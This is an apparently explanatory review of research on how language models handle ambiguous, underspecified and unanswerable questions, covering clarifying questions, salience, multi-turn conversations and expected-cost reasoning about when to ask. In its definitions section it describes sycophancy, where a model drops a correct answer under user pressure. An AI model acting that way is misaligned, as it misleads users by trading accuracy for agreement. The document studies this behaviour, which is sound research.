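# Do language models settle ambiguous questions too soon? Closure, salience and sycophancy under pressure

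## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people use them to look up facts, get advice and make decisions. Many of the questions people type have more than one reading, and some have no answer. People often complain that assistants settle such questions too soon, giving one confident answer when they should ask what the user meant or admit that nobody can tell, and that they then abandon good answers when the user objects. These complaints cover several behaviours that may have quite different causes.

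Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, a study of whether models ask for clarification, give a small example: "Who played Annie?" The answer depends on the film. Aileen Quinn played her in 1982, Alicia Morton in the 1999 television film and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014. An assistant could reply in four ways:

- It names one actress, say Quinn, and stops.
- It names all three, each with her film.
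- It asks which film the user means.
- It agrees with whichever name the user insists on.

Any of these replies can be right. Naming Quinn is fine if the user has just been talking about the 1982 film. A list of three names takes one line and spares the user another message. A clarifying question is one whose answer would decide between readings or supply missing information. It makes more sense when the full list would be long. Even agreement can be right, for a reason explained below.

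### Ambiguous, underspecified, unanswerable

A question is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading and those readings have different answers. There is more than one film called *Annie*, but that does not make "Which comic strip does Annie come from?" ambiguous, because the answer is *Little Orphan Annie* whichever film the user has in mind. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, applies the same test. Its prompt for generating alternative readings of a question allows only those that lead to different correct answers.

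Ambiguity often does not show in the wording. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took real Google queries and had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. One query asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has two plausible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Ambiguity therefore depends on the evidence as well as on the question. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is detectable on the surface from ambiguity that only knowledge reveals. "Who won?" plainly lacks something, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks complete to anyone who has heard of only one film. If a model names Quinn and has no record of the other two films, it is ignorant of them and has not closed the question early.

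More than half of the development and test questions in the dataset that Min and colleagues built turned out to have several answers, but that figure is uncertain. Two workers searching independently produced answer lists that matched only moderately (60.8 on a scale to 100 that penalises both missing and surplus answers), so a further worker checked the lists. Min and colleagues concede that it is hard to know when one has found every reading. The list of three films for Annie, for example, omits the 1977 stage musical and the 2021 production *Annie Live!*. Other questions were given too many answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) re-examined questions from the same dataset and found that some labelled ambiguous support only one answer as worded, and the extra answers appear only if one changes the question. A model should not be faulted for giving a single answer to one of these, whatever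 its score.

An underspecified request omits information that the assistant needs to answer well. "Which *Annie* should we watch on Saturday?" leaves out the children's ages and which versions they have already seen, although the words are clear enough and there is no short list of readings to choose from. An unanswerable question is one that the available information does not settle. "Who will play Annie in the next film?" is unanswerable before anyone has cast the part, and asking the user for details will not help. The sensible reply is abstention, which means declining to answer because the information does not support an answer.

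### Closure, salience and pressure

Closure means treating a question as settled by giving one answer, interpretation or recommendation. Premature closure is closure that the available information does not justify.

The answer a model chooses often depends on salience, which is how prominent a reading, cue or suggested answer is through frequency, position or the user's framing. A model might choose the 1982 film because more people have written about it, because it is first in a list of search results, or because the user mentioned the 1980s. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) explicitly rules this out in one of its prompts, which instructs the model to ask the user when a query could have either a well-known or a less common reading. That seems too strict as a general policy, because frequency is evidence about what people mean. If nine in ten people who ask about Annie have the 1982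 film in mind, Quinn is a good first guess. The order in which a search engine returned three pages is much weaker evidence.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Ambiguity complicates this because a model can be confident in an answer but unsure what the user meant. It might be 99% sure that Quinn played Annie in 1982 but only 60% sure that the user is asking about 1982. If it reports 99%, it sounds far more certain than it should that it has answered the user's question.

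Pressure is anything in the conversation that pushes for an answer without adding evidence, such as repetition or a claim of authority. Sycophancy is shifting toward what the user believes, wants or says when the evidence does not call for it. Suppose the assistant has said that Quinn played Annie, and the user replies, "No, it was Quvenzhané Wallis." Agreeing would not be sycophantic, because Wallis did play Annie and the objection is good evidence that the user meant the 2014 film. If the user instead says, "I mean the 1982 film, and it was Alicia Morton, I work in the industry," agreeing would be sycophantic, because nothing in that message is evidence of who played the part.

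When a model gives way to a user, whether this is a flip or deference depends on what the model can do by itself. A flip is when the model abandons, under pressure, an answer it can reach alone. For example, it might reliably name Quinn for the 1982 film when nobody argues, but drop her when the user objects. Deference is when the model adopts the user's answer to a problem it cannot reliably solve, such as a question about a school production it has no record of. Deference can be reasonable, since the user may have seen the production.

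### Two ideas from human psychology

Psychologists studied early commitment in people long before it became a concern in chatbots. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Its strength varies from person to person, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. It produces urgency, the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, and permanence, the inclination to keep it for as long as possible. The paper's subtitle calls these "seizing" and "freezing". A person seizes on information that allows a judgement, then freezes on that judgement and takes in little of what comes later.

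Someone at a noisy party who hears "Annie" and immediately says "Aileen Quinn" has seized on an answer. If his friend adds that she saw the film when it came out in 2014, and he still says Quinn, he has frozen on it. *Need for Cognitive Closure Modulates How Perceptual Decisions Are Affected* lists noise, time pressure, boredom and fatigue among the conditions that strengthen the need for closure. It attributes the strength of that need to the benefits and drawbacks a person sees in having an answer or going without one.

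Closing one's mind is not in itself a fault. Kruglanski argues in *The Need for Closure*, a summary of his research, that nobody could form a judgement or make a decision without doing so.

The need for closure is also a need for any firm answer, whatever its content. Kruglanski distinguishes it from needs for specific closures, where a person wants one particular answer. Kunda (1990) examines that second kind of want in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is. In experiments she reviews, subjects told that they would have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned of the requirement before they saw the evidence.

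People with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion. According to Kunda, they search memory for beliefs and rules that support it, build from these a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case holds up. They do not notice that their search was one-sided. In one experiment, subjects whom the researchers had led to think well of introversion were quicker to recall times they had behaved like introverts. The effect had limits, though. In related work, extraverts still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had praised. Ambiguity makes it easier to reach the desired conclusion. People rate themselves above average more readily on vague traits than on precise ones, and they do so less when researchers give them a specific definition to apply.

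Kruglanski and Webster, in a chapter with the same title as their paper, hold that people with a stronger need for closure process less information. Kunda allows that a directional goal may lengthen the process, because building a case takes effort. A long argument that reaches a convenient conclusion therefore fits her account much better than theirs. In the Annie example, a pull toward any firm answer would make an assistant name somebody, while a directional pull toward the user's view would make the name change with the user's suggestion.

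In the 1970s, critics objected that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. They argued that people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda replied that, in one large group of experiments, attitudes shifted only when subjects felt arousal they could not attribute to another source, which suggests that something besides inference was involved. Language models have no obvious counterpart to arousal, so the objection is harder to answer for them than it was for people.

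Applying either idea to a model means hypothesising that its replies change with conditions in the way the theory describes. The standard questionnaire for people, from *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994), covers decisiveness and close-mindedness but also discomfort with ambiguity and a desire for predictability. Critics object that the scale measures several things, while *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying* defends the use of a single total score. An observer can look for quick and stubborn commitment in a transcript. Discomfort is harder to establish that way, but the hypothesis is about behaviour and does not presuppose feelings.

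### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting model continues the text it is given, so it may follow "Who played Annie?" with an answer or with more quiz questions. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on rewards. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score well. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the key. Each stage suggests a simple explanation for a confident answer of "Aileen Quinn". The 1982 film may dominate the training text, the people comparing replies may like short ones, or the answer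 key may hold a single name. Su and Cardie suspect that rewards for seeming helpful teach models to hide ambiguity they can detect, though their experiments tested finished models and did not vary the training.

### What would count as a drift toward closure

Showing that a language model drifts toward closure takes more than a confident answer. It requires a baseline for comparison and evidence that the model commits itself more than the available information, or the stated consequences of an error, justify.

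A scoring rule makes "justifies" precise. Let a right answer score 1 point, a wrong one lose *c* points and an abstention score 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being what the user needs, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Suppose the chance that the user means the 1982 film is 0.6 and the model has the cast right. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so naming Quinn is better than abstaining. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8, so abstaining is better. If a model is told about the higher penalty, has no new information and still names Quinn alone, it is committing itself too far.

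Asking also takes the user's time, so we deduct *k* points for it. Assuming that the user replies and the model then answers correctly, asking scores 1 − *k*, which beats naming one actress when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)(1 + *c*). With *p* at 0.6 and a penalty *c* of 1, asking is better than naming one actress as long as *k* is below 0.8. Listing all three may well beat both, so a fair test has to allow that reply.

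The right baseline depends on which innocent explanation one wants to exclude.

| Innocent explanation for "Aileen Quinn" | Comparison that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no record of the other films | Ask it who played Annie in 1999 and in 2014 |
| Most people who ask do mean the 1982 film | Find out what a sample of users meant |
| The instructions demanded one short answer | Repeat the question with listing and asking explicitly allowed |
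| The user's objection contained real information | Repeat the objection with the information removed |

Even strong evidence of drift doesn't establish its cause. "Motivated resolution" is a working label, not an established term, for settling an ambiguity because of some influence other than the evidence. To justify using the label, an experiment has to vary the suspected influence (such as the user's stated preference or a reward for finishing quickly) while keeping the evidence fixed, and find that the answer changes with that influence.

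## Answering an ambiguous question instead of asking

An assistant that names Aileen Quinn without asking which film the user meant may have missed the ambiguity, or detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie tested for each possibility separately. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues built from Google queries. Its annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. The dataset also contains 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each narrowed to a single reading, as "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" narrows the original.

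Su and Cardie tested ten models: six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In one test, they told the model to answer the question directly. In the other, they gave it a description of ambiguity and told it to label the question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain why and list any readings. They ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages attached. They then used a separate model, GPT-5 nano, to record whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

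### Do the models know?

Most of the models classified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly when asked to label them, but when they were asked to answer, typically more than 95% of replies contained an answer. Without passages, the models asked a clarifying question for between 0.2% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 4.9% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

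Accuracy on ambiguous questions alone doesn't show that a model knows they are ambiguous, because a model that called every question ambiguous would get 100% of them right. A better measure is how much more often a model flags an ambiguous question (a hit) than a clear one (a false alarm). The percentages below are calculated from the accuracies that Su and Cardie report for the test without passages.

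| Model | Hits | False alarms | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |

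With samples of this size, a difference of less than about six points could be chance, so the bottom three models show no detectable ability to recognise ambiguity. The best models show a slight ability. A question from this sample that GPT-4.1 flags has a 66% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 57.5% for one picked at random. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever GPT-4.1 labelled a question ambiguous would also ask about half of the clear questions.

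Some of the false alarms may be questions that really are ambiguous, since annotators can miss readings. The rewrites are a stricter check because the annotators wrote each one to have a single reading, and GPT-4o still called 65% of them ambiguous. The labelling prompt probably contributed. It defines a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different "time periods, or contexts", and almost any question could if the reader tries hard enough to find them.

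The models' few clarifying questions show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked mostly when a question was ambiguous (2.3% of ambiguous questions and 0.2% of clear ones). Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more than any other model, but it asked about clear questions (5.4%) about as often as ambiguous ones (4.9%), so asking more did not mean it was better at recognising ambiguity.

The "not showing" half has better support, though an instruction to answer directly discourages asking. An appendix repeats the accuracy measurements in a mode named "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4.1 scored 52.0% on ambiguous questions in that mode and 53.2% without it, so it can hardly have started refusing most of them. GPT-5 nano's records are also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, they show an answer in 99.5% of replies, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. At least 99.2% of replies should therefore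 be plain answers, but the reported figure is 91.7%. Errors of that size are too small to hide a habit of asking, but they make small differences between models meaningless.

The ten models date from 2023 to 2025. The methods section lists Claude 3.5 but the appendix lists Claude 4.5, so it is unclear which version produced each Claude result. Evidence on newer models comes from tests with simulated users, described below.

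### What retrieved passages do

Many assistants search for documents before they reply. In Su and Cardie's experiment, attaching Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. It also led models to ask even fewer clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them, while Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 4.9% to 2.4%. OpenAI's models almost never asked, even without the passages.

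Su and Cardie suggest that passages act as a cue that a question is answerable. If the search returns an article with the cast of the 1982 film, the page contains an answer but no sign that two other films exist. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their labelling results fit it only partly. If passages just made every question look answerable, hits (ambiguous questions flagged as ambiguous) and false alarms (clear questions flagged as ambiguous) should fall by similar amounts. But GPT-4o's false alarms fell by 26 points and its hits by 18, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's false alarms fell by 23 points and its hits by 5. The gap between hits and false alarms widened for nine of the ten models, from an average of about 12 points to about 21.

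So the passages helped the models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, perhaps because AmbigQA's annotators had also worked from Wikipedia. Some of the drop in asking is an improvement. With passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly stopped asking about clear questions (from 5.4% to 0.5%) but still asked about ambiguous ones half as often as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop is a loss, but it amounts to about a dozen questions. A better experiment would keep the question the same and vary whether the passages cover one film or all three. If the cue explanation is right, models would stop asking in both cases.

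### When asking is the better reply

A model that rarely asks is at fault only if asking would have served the user better. Suppose the chances that a user means the 1982, 2014 and 1999 films are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the model knows all three casts. Under the scoring rule introduced earlier, a wrong answer scores 1 + *c* less than a right one. Naming Quinn alone has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.4(1 + *c*). Asking is better if the penalty for a question is smaller than that.

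Suppose asking a question carries a loss of 1, and Quinn has a 40% chance of being the wrong answer. If an error carries a loss of 10, because the user is about to print the name in a programme, naming Quinn has an expected loss of 4 and the model should ask. If an error carries a loss of 2, because the user is only curious, the expected loss is 0.8 and the model should answer. Asking and answering have the same expected loss when an error carries a loss of 2.5.

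Answering every reading changes the picture. Suppose each additional name costs the user 0.3 to read.

| Reply | Expected cost if an error costs 10 | Expected cost if an error costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name Quinn only | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Name Quinn and Wallis | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Name all three | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask which film | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Asking is never the best reply here, but it can be when answers are long. If each additional answer were a page of code with a reading penalty of 2, giving all three would carry a penalty of 4. The model should then ask when the penalty for an error is 10 and give one answer when it is 2.

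*Value of Information* (2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule for assistants. The assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it computes

net value = (expected result after hearing the reply) − (expected result of acting now) − (cost of asking).

The model asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero, so the wording of the question matters. "Which film do you mean?" removes the whole 0.4 risk of error. "Do you mean the 1982 film?" leaves a risk of 0.1, because after a "no" the model would name Wallis and be wrong whenever the user meant the 1999 film. If the penalty for an error is 3, the open question has a net value of 0.2 and the yes-or-no question has a net value of −0.1, so the model would ask the open question.

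This way of thinking is older than chatbots. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to Horvitz's design principles, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering the burden of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies a related idea to people. It models their choice between asking and acting using expected regret, which is how much worse an action is likely to turn out than the best action available with full information.

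By this standard, the near absence of clarifying questions in Su and Cardie's experiment is only weak evidence that the models settled too soon. AmbigQA consists of trivia questions with short answers, so listing the possible answers is often better than asking which reading the user meant. GPT-5 nano put a reply listing all three actresses in the same category as a reply naming only Quinn, counting both as answers, so the results do not show how often models settled on one reading. A complete list also requires knowledge that the models often lacked. GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for only 21% of the ambiguous questions. If models asked at the same rate even when errors were more serious, that would be stronger evidence of premature closure, but Su and Cardie did not vary the stakes.

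### Scoring assistants with simulated users

To test whether a clarifying question helped, researchers need someone to answer it, and they usually use another language model. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* gives each simulated user one intended reading, written as a short list of preferences such as "the 2014 film". GPT-5 plays the user and may reveal only what is on the list. If the assistant asks about a listed preference, the user states it. If it asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement. The user also corrects the assistant if it answers for the wrong film. The conversation ends when the answer fits the intended reading, or after ten turns.

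Restricting the simulated user in this way makes the test more stable. When the user was only prompted to act like a person with those preferences, GPT-5.4's measured accuracy was 63% with GPT-5 playing the user and 45% with Phi-4, a weaker model. With the restricted user, it was about 62% in both cases.

The scoring counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as faults. Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when the assistant has little information. For a query with two readings, an early irrelevant question counts half as much as a repeated one.

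This test covers two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their instructions for AmbigQA explained how to ask for clarification and showed an example, but both models still mostly answered in the first turn. GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88, with few repeated or irrelevant questions. Tests on database queries and charts showed the same pattern. The tendency to answer instead of asking also appears, then, in models released well after the ones Su and Cardie tested.

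How bad this looks depends on how the benchmark weights the readings. It turns 1,142 AmbigQA queries into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, and counts them all equally. A model that always answered one valid reading and never asked would have a faultless conversation 31.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 had one 31.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 30.5%. If 60% of real users mean the 1982 film, a model that names Quinn would satisfy 60% of them, but it would succeed in only one of the benchmark's three conversations for that question.

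The researchers also tried two prompts that make GPT-5.4 ask more questions. One told it that the queries were ambiguous and that it must always clarify before answering. Wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2 and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The model kept asking about points the user had already settled. The other prompt, based on a review of faults in 600 conversations, told the model to ask only about genuine ambiguities, accept each reply as final and put all its questions in one message. With this prompt, wrong assumptions fell to 0.68 per conversation and conversations averaged 2.1 turns.

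Each wrong assumption avoided took about 4.3 additional turns with the always-ask prompt and 1.5 with the careful one. By the calculation above, if an error is ten times as bad as an extra turn, both prompts are worth using, and the always-ask prompt has the larger total benefit. If an error is only twice as bad, only the careful prompt is worth using, and barely. Both estimates overstate the benefit of asking, because every query in the test was ambiguous and both prompts stated this. In ordinary use, an assistant would also ask some of these questions when the request was clear. The scoring also treats a list of answers as a series of separate guesses, so it leaves out the option that did best in the table of expected costs.

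Asking also helps only if the model uses the reply. *FinInteract* (2026) compares models that can only search for information with models that can also question a simulated user, on ambiguous financial questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4o asked about the right kind of ambiguity 94% of the time and GPT-5 86% of the time, but only GPT-5 became more accurate as a result. The paper attributes GPT-4o's lack of improvement to a failure to use the clarification it received. In a preliminary run with seven newer models, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5, only Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly gained from interaction. That run had 50 questions per condition, so it could easily have missed a change of ten points in either direction.

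If a model ignores half of the replies and falls back on its first guess, it still has a 0.2 risk of error after asking about Annie. With a penalty of 3 for an error, the expected penalty would then be 1.6 for asking and 1.2 for naming Quinn. A model that is bad at using replies may therefore do better by not asking, although the real remedy is to make it better at using them.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

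Users often supply missing details without being asked, one message at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied what happens when an assistant answers before the user has finished. They split complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, at most one detail per turn.

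The right answer is five hours, since Jay gains a net 12 snowballs an hour after accounting for melting. An assistant that has been given the rate and the target, but not told about the melting, may answer three hours. That answer then stays in the conversation as part of the model's input for each later reply.

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on 600 requests covering programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. GPT-4o mini played the user. Scores were on average 39% lower when the request came in pieces than when it came whole. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the request had not destroyed information. Early guesses were not penalized in themselves. The conversation ended as soon as any attempt was right, so a model that guessed at every turn had more chances to succeed.

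Performance suffered mainly because the models became less consistent. Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times. The score of a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but their success in any given run depended much more on luck.

In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to assumptions in the early attempt that conflict with what the user adds later. But this is a correlation across different conversations, and the problems that models answered early may have been harder for other reasons. Waiting longest was not always best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first attempted an answer in the fourth fifth of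 the conversation, and 50.2 when it waited until the last. The same analysis was not possible for the other four tasks, because models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a cause. After giving the last piece of the request, the user repeated all of it in one message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it received all the pieces together at the start. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering its score.

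Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the drop in performance when a request arrives in pieces. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". If premature answers were the main problem, removing them should have restored most of the lost performance. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering roughly a seventh of the average loss of about 19 points across the five models tested.

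That small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, erasing the replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Scores for software commands rose by 22 points, while scores for programming fell by 13, perhaps because a draft program is useful to build on even if it has mistakes. Li and colleagues also erased one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64% of them at least one deletion improved the result. That figure is probably too high, since each conversation got about six tries and a rerun with nothing deleted sometimes succeeds by luck. When they repeated 60 of the most effective deletions, 72% gave the same kind of result all three times.

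All five models performed worse when requests came in pieces, but the two newest lost the least. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a model trained to be helpful behaves rationally when it gives a provisional answer for a typical user instead of asking question after question. They think the model goes wrong when it interprets the user's next message. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption and only adds another detail, which the model takes as a sign that its answer was fine.

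To test their account, Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 when it received the request in pieces and about 91 when it received the whole request at once (the mean of its four task scores, although the paper prints 92.7). Rewriting the conversation raised the score from 48.5 to 72.6, recovering more than half of the loss without any clarifying questions. They also claim that better models cannot solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That explanation fits the first few turns, when an assistant has to choose between guessing, asking and waiting, but not the last turn of their experiment, by which point the user has supplied every detail.

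*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* gives some support to their point about the silent user. Its simulated user objects to wrong assumptions, and although GPT-5.4 usually guessed first there too, its conversations reached the intended reading in about two turns. But the questions were mostly short and factual, with one detail to settle. A correction may help less with a half-written program that already rests on several wrong assumptions.

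## Which interpretation a model chooses

A model that answers "Who played Annie?" with a single name has settled on one film. One simple hypothesis is that it chooses the most salient reading, meaning the one that is most frequent in the training text, most recent in the conversation or most strongly cued. If so, it will usually say Quinn, but it will say Wallis if the user has just pasted in a review of the 2014 film. The most salient reading is often also the best guess, so the useful tests are those where the evidence favors a less salient one.

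### Familiar meanings in people

Psychologists have long studied the same problem with single words. In *Salient meanings*, Peleg and Giora describe Giora's graded salience hypothesis, which says that people process an ambiguous word in two ways at once. One process looks up the word's meanings and reaches the salient ones fastest. A meaning is salient if it is familiar, conventional, frequent or prototypical. The other process uses context to predict what is coming. Context can bring the right meaning to mind early, but it cannot stop the first process from activating a familiar meaning that doesn't fit.

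The evidence comes from priming experiments, which rely on people responding faster to a word if they have just read something related to it. Vu and colleagues had people read "The gardener dug a hole. He inserted the bulb." Right after "bulb", people responded faster to "flowers" but not to "light". According to a rival theory that Kellas and colleagues defend, this happens because a strong context activates only the meaning that fits. Peleg and Giora thought people had used the context to predict flower bulbs before they reached the word. With a colleague, they moved "bulb" to the start of its sentence ("The bulb was inserted"), where prediction is weaker, and tested people immediately after it. This time people responded faster to both "flower" and "light".

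People can activate a meaning without choosing it. Participants in the experiment presumably did not conclude that the gardener had planted a lamp. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a familiar reading that still influences the answer after the question has ruled it out.

### When the question names the reading

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*. They gave six models questions from AmbigQA, using the annotators' narrower rewrites wherever a question was ambiguous. They checked whether each answer was right for the reading named in the question and whether it was right for any reading of the original. Qwen3-14B was right for the named reading 42.8% of the time and for at least one reading 49.3% of the time. The difference consists of answers that were right only for a reading the question hadn't named, such as "Aileen Quinn"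 for a question about the 2014 film. These answers account for about 11% of the ambiguous questions, which made up 58.5% of the set. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure is about 9%.

Baan and colleagues suggest that models may presuppose a salient reading so strongly that they ignore the wording. They add that the models may lack the information to answer under the other reading. A model that has no record of the 2014 cast but has to answer will probably name an actress it associates with Annie. Such a bad guess doesn't show that the model misread the question.

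Models also favor familiar names when a question is unambiguous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and measured each option's fame by its Wikipedia page views. The models tended to pick famous wrong options over obscure right ones. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici, who has about a third as many page views. The model gave its choice a probability of only 0.276, so fame may have decided a close choice.

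### The nearest noun

In the sentence "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard," either the son or the man could have the beard. In *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B 96 ambiguous sentences of this kind in each of six languages. The models had to choose between the two nouns. In English, they chose the far noun (the son) between 15% and 20% of the time, while the 65 English speakers who took the same test chose it 27% of the time. Both people and models therefore preferred the near noun (the man) in English, and the models' preference was slightly stronger.

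The models differ from people in the other languages. Earlier studies found that speakers of Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish prefer the far noun, but the study did not test speakers of these languages itself. The table averages Lee and colleagues' results over the three models and three orderings of the answer options.

| Language | Noun people prefer | How often models chose the far noun |
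| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | Near | 15% |
| English | Near | 17% |
| Korean | Far | 28% |
| Japanese | Far | 33% |
| Spanish | Far | 40% |
| Russian | Far | 46% |

The averages suggest that the models adapt partly to each language's preferences, since they chose the far noun more often in all four languages where people prefer it. Llama 3.1 chose it more than half the time in Russian and Spanish. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models do not adapt. One explanation they offer is that the models learned mostly from languages like English and apply English preferences to other languages, which would be an effect of frequency.

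They also report that the order of the answer options made little difference, but in their figures the model chose the far noun more often when it was the second option in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and language. In Spanish, Claude chose it 14.6% of the time when it came first and 37.5% when it came second. The order of the options is not evidence about who had the beard, so this is a clear case of salience changing an answer.

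Evidence can also overcome the preference for the near noun. When the sentence was about "the son of the woman who had a beard", GPT-4o chose the son 74% of the time, Claude 73%, people 64% and Llama 58%. The son is plainly the better guess, though Lee and colleagues call the models rigid for following stereotypes here. *Missing the cues* found that Claude 3.5 models often switched to the far noun when the near one was implausible, but GPT-based models rarely did. It also found that the format of the prompt affected the choice.

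### Naming someone and noticing the ambiguity

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can resolve a pronoun when its referent is clear and notice when it is ambiguous. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is most naturally Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman. The study ran GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B three times on each of 962 clear and 968 ambiguous sentences. The table gives some of the results.

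| Who answered | Instructions | Right person in clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed in ambiguous sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Say "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 37.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | Wait, can the ambiguity be resolved? | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
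| Llama 3.1 | Say "Ambiguous" if it is | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Think step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| People | Five-point questionnaire | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Shore and colleagues conclude that the models can do either task but not both at once. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the same trade-off.

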